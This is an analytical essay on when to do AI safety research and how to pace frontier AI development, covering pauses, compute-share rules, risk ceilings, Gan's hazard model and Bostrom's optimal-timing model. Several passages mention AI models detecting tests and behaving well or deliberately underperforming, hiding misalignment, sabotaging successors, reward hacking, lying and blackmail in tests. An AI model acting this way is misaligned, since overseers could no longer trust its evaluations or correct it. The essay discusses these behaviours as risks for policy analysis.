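Safety research done too early may address the wrong danger. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher might spend ten years on a kind of AI that nobody ends up building, or on a problem that ordinary engineers would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

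Other work is worth more when people do it early. Choosing a better direction or learning a skill helps for longer if it happens sooner. Recruiting people early is especially valuable because they can recruit others. Ord also mentions research that must be done in stages, each building on the one before. If a method needs five six-month stages, it takes 30 months however many people work on it. He was least sure how much this last reason matters.

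His advice was to spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and to leave most of the specific research until later. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. A field that grows by 20 percent a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large in three. With forecasts as short as those of late 2026, the same reasoning favors direct work on existing models.

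Events since 2014 partly support his point about nearsightedness. Few people then expected the leading systems to be language models, and much of what researchers now study, such as emergent misalignment, would have been hard to investigate without them. But early work on reward hacking addressed a problem that developers still have.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and concentrate on risks that might arrive soon. If a danger comes early, only the people already at work can help, whereas many more people will have worked on one that comes late, so each additional person adds less.

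This effect can be strong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI becomes dangerous early and an 80 percent chance that it becomes dangerous late, and that 100 people will have worked on the problem by the early date and 1,000 by the late date. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there, someone who prepares for the early case contributes 0.2/100, and someone who prepares for the late case contributes 0.8/1,000. Preparing for the early case is then 2.5 times as valuable, even though it is less likely. This holds only if the work for the early case can be finished in time, since otherwise it has no value however few people are doing it.

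In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, so people should divide their efforts among the possible dates. A field can prepare for several dates even though a single researcher may have to bet on one.

### Measures that are ready at any time

Google DeepMind has to make this choice for its own models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) finds it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it favors "anytime" measures, which the company could put in place quickly if it had to. These measures fit the way the company already trains models, and include better supervision during training and monitoring during use. Other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

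How much chance of success a company should give up to have a method sooner depends on the deadline. One method might be available today with a 50 percent chance of working, while another has a 90 percent chance but takes six years to develop. The longer of the two forecasts used earlier gives an even chance that the point of no return arrives within four years. Under that forecast, the slower method has a 35 percent chance of being ready in time, which makes its overall chance of success 32 percent. It becomes the better choice only if the even-chance date is more than about seven years away. A company that has the resources for both would do better still by using the first while it develops the second.

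Shah and colleagues also assume that general ability won't make large jumps without large increases in computing power or research effort, so developers can test each safety measure on slightly stronger models and correct it. They don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. If automated research produced several such improvements within a few months, their approach would need AI to do more of the safety work. They also leave new risks from superintelligence to future work, so their approach is least developed for the systems that most worry Irving and Yudkowsky.

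### If-then commitments

Governments and companies can act early while still waiting for evidence, by agreeing now on what they will do if a particular sign of danger appears. This kind of if-then commitment specifies a threshold, such as a model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, and a response, such as withholding the model until its safeguards pass a test.

People who disagree about the danger can support the same commitment to respond if a threshold is reached, provided they trust the threshold. If the response would cost $100, someone who sees a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold faces an expected cost of $5. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance faces an expected cost of $90, but also expects the response to be necessary.

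The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, made such a proposal in 2026 in response to the employees' statement on pacing. It wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and how much of it is too much. If a company crosses that threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computers from that research to other work, such as making the next steps safer, strengthening society's defenses, or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

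Until then, the Institute for Progress recommends measures that people are unlikely to regret. These should target serious and irreversible harms, cost little or bring other benefits if the danger proves small, and avoid slowing the spread of useful AI. They should also avoid penalizing careful companies and countries or creating a regulator that somebody could misuse. The think tank's 23 recommendations include better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which would be useful even if AI never automated its own development. It also worries that waiting without a plan could lead a frightened public to demand something crude, such as a ban on new data centers.

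In a follow-up article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would write guidelines containing the thresholds. Crossing one would lead to "consideration" of moving resources. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves the hardest decision until after a threshold is crossed, when each month of argument does the most harm.

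### Would anyone see the trigger in time?

A threshold for action has to be well below the dangerous level, because AI keeps improving while people respond. Testing a model might take three months, and moving people and computers might take another six. The Institute for Progress used a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, the length grows 2.4-fold in nine months, so a threshold at 40 percent of the dangerous level would be early enough. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows 5.7-fold over the same period, and the threshold would have to be below 18 percent. A threshold at 40 percent would then leave less than five months to respond. These calculations assume a known dangerous level, but nobody knows what that level is.

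Measurement error adds to the problem. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a range that wide and time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a company that waits for the bottom of the range to pass a threshold responds about 13 months later than one that responds when the top does. How much proof a company requires before responding can therefore matter more than the exact threshold.

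Automated research is especially hard to catch by waiting for evidence. The Institute for Progress reported that Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress with its newest models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's assessment that Anthropic had sped up came only in November. A regulator watching public benchmarks in August could reasonably have concluded that there had been no speed-up yet.

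AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions models that can tell when they are in a test. Such models could behave well in tests and stay below a threshold for misbehavior while the danger grew. Thresholds for ability have a similar weakness if a model can deliberately do badly.

Some triggers are easier to observe than others. Li Gan lists what a regulator would have to check to enforce different limits on AI development. To enforce a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe, it would need outside assessors' estimates of that risk. To enforce a pause, it would have to confirm that no computers are training or improving models. To enforce a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, it would have to know which model the researchers use. A regulator can check computers and models more directly than a probability of catastrophe,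 but they are cruder signs of danger, since a better algorithm can make the same computers far more productive.

Even these checks need equipment and access that regulators mostly lack. Fist and colleagues write that no technology for verifying how AI chips are used is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are working on it. An agreement between rival countries would depend on that technology, so work on it has to start long before anyone reaches the threshold.

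Developers can gain time by acting on forecasts. Shah and colleagues recommend preparing safeguards according to when a model is likely to reach a threshold, and Anthropic's policy on accelerated research already works partly this way. But forecasts are easier to dispute than test results, and a company under pressure can find a reassuring one.

A regulator could reverse the burden of proof instead. A company would have to show every few months that its models were still below the threshold, and the safeguard would apply automatically if it could not. Uncertain measurements would then trigger the safeguard rather than delay it. This would cause more false alarms, which are easy to accept when the response is a light one, such as closer monitoring. Halting development would require stronger evidence or a higher estimate of the danger.

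## Can slower development give safety research enough time?

Most proposed responses to automated AI research involve slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that this made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for using the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

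Whether he is right depends partly on how companies would use the year, which governments can influence. It also depends on how much safer a year of research would make the next model, and nobody has measured that.

### Options for slowing a company down

In August 2026, a week after the employees' statement on pacing, the AI Futures Project published four options that the US government could impose on American companies.

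The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company keeps for itself. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, which is relatively easy to check. But a company could stockpile training data for use after the pause, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The group regards a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

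Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities. Auditors with wide access inside the company would check where the compute goes. Because much research serves both safety and capabilities, they would struggle to tell the two apart, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If it used that share to build stronger models, it would be paying for research that its competitors get free. But companies won't use their best secret methods in work they have to publish, so the research may be less relevant to the most dangerous models. The rule would also have to forbid companies from evading the customer share by having an outside firm generate training data with their models and sell it back to them.

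The government could instead require companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to inspect what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. This rule would delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor. It might also appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research much, because if they are right, the rule would barely slow companies' research. The rule's weakness is that companies would want exceptions to use new models for testing, monitoring and safety work, and they could disguise other research as one of these.

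The last option limits the danger itself, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would work inside each company to estimate the risk. This rewards anything that makes a company safer, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved or choosing a less efficient design that people can understand. But the assessors would have to quantify something nobody can observe. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. The rule also gives companies little reason to do research that helps only with later models. The group admits that 1 percent is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

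In August the group thought a risk limit was probably the ideal system. By December it preferred caps on research compute (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Companies have so far accepted much smaller steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the end of the takeoff period by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the policy lasted throughout the takeoff. The company has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training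 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland's group calculates that delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty.

The United States can't slow down alone for long without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks China is four to eight months behind, but estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they learn from American models and methods.

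### Ten years by agreement

A longer delay would need other countries to join. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explains why he thinks a few months would not be enough. A misaligned model that understands its situation may hide its misalignment, so developers can't rely on finding each fault and fixing it. They may also have to stop and restart training with a different design several times on the way to superintelligence. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough for human researchers. The plan is therefore to pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top experts, and have very large numbers of these systems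 work on alignment, which helps only if the systems are trustworthy.

Under the plan, companies would publish nearly everything about how they train AI, and each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. According to the plan, this is feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. The countries would also agree to destroy the data centers built since the deal if it collapsed. Otherwise, because compute would keep growing during the slowdown, a new race could start with ten or a hundred times as much of it and go much faster than the old one.

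A Semafor columnist compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Its authors put the chance of such a deal at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even with a deal there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. For someone who otherwise expects a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, a 20 percent chance of the deal lowers the total risk only to 43 percent. Kokotajlo answers in Axios' *First look* that recommending what would be good is still worthwhile, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

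### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks slowing down is not enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

Scher and colleagues argue that training sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Companies have not managed to fix much easier problems, such as reward hacking and lying to users, and they might get no second attempt with a superintelligence. Licensing careful companies wouldn't solve this, because regulators don't know how to align such a system either. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would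 be far more risk than society accepts from nuclear power. If they are right that no solution is close, a company that proceeds slowly will only delay the disaster.

The agreement would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and authorities would monitor runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the agreement would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

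A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today. So the agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, with interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new algorithm can fit in a short file, which is harder for inspectors to track than chips.

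Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, half the time the AI Futures Project estimates. They think a pact between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. They acknowledge that a worldwide halt would give up real benefits and America's lead, and that governments don't currently want one.

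Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. The AI Futures Project has moved closer to MIRI's position. Lifland writes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

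MIRI and the AI Futures Project also disagree about where to stop. AI 2040 lets AI reach the level of top experts first, while MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research. Bensinger and colleagues, who also write for MIRI, doubt that AI would stay near human level for long, because the Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training. But an enforced pause would keep AI at expert level by stopping people from improving it, so the example mainly shows how dangerous it could be if someone broke the pause.

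### How much must researchers learn?

Amodei hopes for a year or two of extra time for safety research, Kokotajlo wants about ten years, and MIRI would accept several decades. Much of this disagreement is about how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan makes an explicit assumption about this rate in a model of a single AI company. The model covers the takeoff period, during which capability F rises from 0 to 1.

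The company's compute doubles every six months. At full speed it spends 45 percent on customers, 50 percent on capability research and 5 percent on safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against the current model and every later one. The hazard rate per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The first term is state hazard, which comes from operating a model of capability F. The second is step hazard, which is k(F) per unit of new capability multiplied by the speed of advance. Knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, halving them with each increase of 0.69.

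A regulator wants to make two promises. The first, a risk ceiling, is that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second, a development deadline, is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival can't take the lead.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To keep the first promise, the company needs 2.82·e^(−S) ≤ 0.0492, which means

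S ≥ ln(57.3) ≈ 4.05.

That is nearly six halvings. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share adds 0.086 to S. Giving it all the compute means 20 times as much, but with diminishing returns this makes learning only 0.5 + 0.5·√20, or 2.74, times as fast. The company can therefore add at most 0.236 a month, and the minimum learning time is

4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

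The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, it needs at least 17.2 months, so there is enough time. If it is only half as productive, the minimum doubles to more than 34 months. Below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed productivity, no rule makes it possible to keep both promises. Pausing at a different time or changing the order of the research doesn't help, because the minimum already assumes that safety research uses every computer for the whole period.

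The first row below is Gan's scenario, and the others apply the same formula to different assumptions.

| Assumption | Minimum learning time | Productivity needed, relative to Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| Ceiling twice as high | 14.2 months | 0.47 |
| Rival needs 6 months to catch up | 17.2 months | 0.72 |
| Rival needs 24 months to catch up | 17.2 months | 0.41 |
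| Full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75, same ceiling | 10.5 months | 0.35 |
| Extra compute doesn't speed up safety research | 47 months | 1.57 |

Doubling the permitted danger saves only three months, because it removes one of the six halvings. The last row matters more. If safety research consists of stages that take a fixed time no matter how many computers are available, as Kokotajlo's repeated restarts suggest, the company can't keep both promises even at the assumed productivity.

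The formula also shows how informed people can reach such different policies by making different assumptions about how productive safety research is. If it is a tenth as productive as in Gan's scenario, the minimum learning time is 172 months, more than 14 years. A year of pacing would then do little, and only something like MIRI's halt would meet the ceiling.

### Learning first

Having enough time for the research doesn't guarantee that a company can build the model. Gan therefore tests a policy called learn-then-replay. The company stops improving its models for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow its original development schedule, exactly one year late, with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. The remaining 87.5 percent goes to safety.

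With this policy, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the scenario. At that productivity, the year of learning adds 1.96 to S and the following 18 months add 2.78, totaling 4.74. The company needs more than 4.05 because it is still advancing when it reaches the final level. In this scenario, step hazard then equals state hazard, so the total hazard is twice as large and must be halved one more time. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the scenario's, Gan's results don't show whether another policy would work.

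Learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at 0.69, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the chance is 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years.

That average includes the first 30 months, when customers get nothing. A company without customers would have trouble paying for compute that doubles every six months, and the policy depends on that growth, which Gan assumes. A regulator who was confident that research is at least as productive as in the scenario could use a gentler version, with 7.5 months of learning and then 39 percent of compute for customers. This would reduce services over five years by 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent.

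### What slowing down does by itself

The same model shows what happens when a company takes longer but learns nothing. With S at zero, the total hazard over the takeoff is

H = ∫₀¹ h(F)·(dt/dF) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF.

Here dt/dF is the time the company spends on each unit of capability. It appears only in the first integral, so slowing down adds state hazard but no step hazard. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, minimum compute shares that stretch the takeoff from 18 to 30 months raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows the company most near the end, when its models are most dangerous.

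A pause at the beginning is an exception, because it lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The company waits while its model is fairly harmless, then uses its larger stock of compute to get through the dangerous levels faster. This assumes that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous, which is questionable when people need time to notice mistakes.

Most of the danger comes very late. Gan assumes that the danger per unit of capability rises ninefold over the takeoff, so three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. At full speed the company covers that half in the last three months, because by then it has more compute and better AI researchers. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end. If the hazard stayed at that final level for one more month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent.

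Time for safety research is therefore most valuable before the danger rises. The benefit of a short pause, per month, is the rate of learning multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of waiting. At the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual share, this is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

The benefit falls over time and becomes negative shortly before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to protect.

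The AI Futures Project had argued for pausing late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems could do better safety research. Gan checks this argument for a 12-month pause. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, starting the pause immediately is still best. If half of what researchers learn early also stops applying to later models, the best time to start is month 9. But waiting until then only reduces the risk from 30 percent to 27 percent, a small gain given that the government might change its mind or miss the date.

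### The same year under different rules

Gan also compares pacing rules by how far each lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent. All but the last rule use the full year of permitted delay. The final column covers ten versions of the model, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger AI systems, and whether danger continues after the takeoff.

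| Rule | Change in risk, main scenario | Range across ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −58.6 points | −71 to −15 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −68 to −21 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −17 to −6 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | −10.5 | −74 to +24 |
| Lag on models used for research | −6.8 | −36 to +12 |
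| More safety research, no slowdown | −29.1 | −44 to −7 |

In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research without any delay does more than twice as much good as a year-long pause during which the compute goes to serving customers. The two best rules combine extra time with a large increase in safety work.

The risk ceiling does poorly partly because of how the company responds to it. In this comparison, the company carries on as usual until it reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to stay under it, which leaves a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe. With the same ceiling, deadline and productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance. Both are allowed because the ceiling limits the hazard each month but not the total. A company that stayed exactly at the monthly limit of 0.0492 for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, which is a 77 percent chance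 of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed.

This gets worse if safety research is less productive. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the company arrives 52 months late in order to stay under the ceiling, and the small monthly risks add up to a total 20 percentage points higher than at full speed. A regulator could instead limit the total risk over the whole takeoff, but the company would still need enough time to learn how to stay within that limit.

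### The number nobody has measured

The precision of these results is misleading. Gan says that the inputs are judgments, not estimates, and most of the important ones come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. That example supposes that regulation would cut the 75 percent risk of a full-speed takeoff to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that the improvement comes from a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research, and calculates that each month of research would then have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. This figure is the group's guess expressed in different units, and no experiment supports it.

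Experiments measure how models behave in tests, not the chance of catastrophe. For example, Anthropic's training on its constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. If the chance of catastrophe had fallen in the same proportion, this training would have added 1.23 to S, as much as five months of the fastest learning in Gan's scenario. But nobody knows how much training that lowers the blackmail rate in a test would reduce the danger from a much stronger model.

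Some of the conclusions hold under different assumptions. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the two critical productivities fall only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50 and from 0.69 to 0.59, although learn-then-replay reduces five-year services by 43 percent. Putting the full-speed risk at 5 or 25 percent doesn't change either productivity, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion.

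The results are more sensitive to whether early lessons last. If half of what researchers learn stops applying by the end of the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, which is higher than the scenario's value. MIRI could also object that the stock may not grow steadily. If alignment depends on an insight that nobody has had, many small improvements might reduce the danger very little until someone has it, and a monthly rate would not describe the progress.

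### Compliance, rivals and what comes after

Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule. In practice, the company would have strong reasons to label capability research as safety research, and even genuine safety research can make AI systems more capable. In the version of Gan's model where a fifth of safety compute makes AI systems more capable, the risk ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points instead of lowering it by 10. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard, but they would underestimate it if an AI system hid its goals.

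The calculation treats the rival only as a fixed limit of 12 months. A real rival might speed up when it saw the leader slow down, or steal the leader's models. If the limit were only six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, learn-then-replay would require a productivity of 0.91. A rival might also slow down, either because it shares the concern or because it has fewer American advances to copy. The AI Futures Project says that American companies can't currently protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they used a slowdown to improve their security, they might end up with a longer lead.

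Finally, the 8 percent risk under learn-then-replay covers only the takeoff. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends once AI beats top experts at virtually everything, perhaps because such an AI, still under control, helps align its successors. An alternative assumption is that the final model stays in use, its state hazard continues from where the takeoff left it, and further safety research at the usual share gradually reduces that hazard. The total risk is then about 39 percent with research at 0.69 of the assumed productivity. This figure still excludes the risk from the step between top-expert AI and superintelligence.

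## How long a delay is worth its cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure both, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. Gan's model leaves out these deaths and counts only the services that customers lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on the deaths and asks how long people now alive should want to wait.

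Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while everyone alive today will die anyway. A sensible patient might still postpone the operation if surgeons were getting better at it.

### Now or never

The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and keep it there. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the chance of failure is x, launching today gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

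(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent.

The limit depends on the size of the benefit. If success added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 percent.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years would score as well as taking a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The calculation measures average life expectancy and ignores how the years are distributed. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer.

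### The timing rule

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Success is then worth 1/m₁ years of life. The risk of failure starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r, so the risk after t years is p = p₀e^(−rt).

Waiting a little longer has two benefits. Research removes risk at the rate rp, which is worth rp/m₁ years of life, and people live through the waiting time itself. The cost is that they may die first, at the rate m₀, and miss a launch worth (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

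rp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Solving for p gives the rule. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

which takes

t* = (1/r) · ln(p₀/p*) years.

If the risk is already below p*, they should launch at once. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50 percent, the rule gives these waits:

| Safety progress, r | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 50% | None |
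| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.08 | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.2 | 11% | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.4 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, leaving little reason to keep waiting, and slow research lowers it too little each year to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. At r = 0.02, a year of waiting lowers a 50 percent risk by only one percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. As in Gan's model, the answer depends on a rate of safety progress that nobody has measured, so two people who both put the risk at 50 percent can reasonably disagree about whether to wait ten years or not at all.

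The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as actually do. At the actual rate of about 0.8 percent, the wait at r = 0.2 would be about 13 years instead of 7.7. The best figure is probably between the two, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

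Bostrom adds several refinements. He discounts later years of life by 3 percent a year, so distant centuries count for little and people gain less from launching early. He then assumes that life after a launch is twice as good, which increases the gain. Finally, he assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

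| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Later years discounted | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The advice is fairly stable in the middle column. In the last column, it changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years and back again because of assumptions about values unrelated to AI. Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers.

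### A short pause near the end

The basic model assumes that safety research moves at a constant speed and that the system is ready to launch today. Bostrom's fuller model drops both assumptions. Before the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test and correct it, and use it to help with the research. He expects this to bring a burst of progress that slows as they solve the easier problems.

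In Bostrom's example, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, then by 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A 50 percent risk would drop to 35 percent in less than four months and to 26 percent after 1.3 years. The next five years would lower it only to 20 percent. Research done before the system is ready, which he assumes lowers the risk by 5 percent a year, would take almost 13 years to reduce it as much as the first 1.3 years with the finished system.

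The best pause therefore tends to be short and late, advice that Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose the system is five years away, the risk of launching is 50 percent today, and research lowers it by 5 percent a year until the system is ready. The best pause is then 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is still about 20 percent. If people could also choose how fast to build the system, the best plan in the model would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent. With a starting risk of 80 percent, it would be better to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2.

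This supports the AI Futures Project's case for a late pause, whereas Gan's model favored an early one. Part of the disagreement is over how dangerous a powerful system is while people study it. Gan's model includes that danger, while Bostrom's main version assumes the finished system is harmless until launch. That assumption is doubtful because the break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models.

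Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous just before the launch, perhaps because weaker AI has spread biological weapons. With a starting risk of 95 percent, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause in the five-year example from 5 years to 1.3. But the calculation includes only a higher rate of ordinary deaths, not the chance that the system escapes during the pause and causes the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent.

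### Letting test results decide

So far the decision-maker has known the risk and could set a date in advance. Bostrom also models a decision-maker who doesn't know the risk. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

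Even this crude test is informative. If the system took the test once on the first day, a pass would lower its estimated risk from 50 percent to 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to 80 percent. But the test distinguishes poorly between moderate risks, because a system with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time and one with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent.

The best plan is then a policy for responding to each test result, which is a form of option value. People launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In the five-year example, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15 to 17 percent. Good results allow earlier launches in that scenario, and the time saved outweighs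 the added risk.

These gains require tests that reveal which systems are dangerous, and people who act on the results. Bostrom stresses the second condition. The first is just as important, because in his model the most dangerous systems almost always fail the tests, whereas a real one might recognize a test and behave well. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, people would learn nothing from a pass.

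### How a pause can backfire

All these models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but in practice nobody controls it. Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. If nobody heeds a call for a pause and no disaster follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility. Governments could also respond to such a call with rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger.

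A pause could change who develops AI. The work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret programs. An exemption for national security could shift the work from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight. Even talk of a pause could intensify the race to develop AI by convincing governments that it is strategically important.

Another problem is that computing power builds up during a pause, so progress afterward could be much more abrupt than if it had never stopped, and people would have had less practice with systems of intermediate strength. The AI 2040 plan also tries to guard against this buildup.

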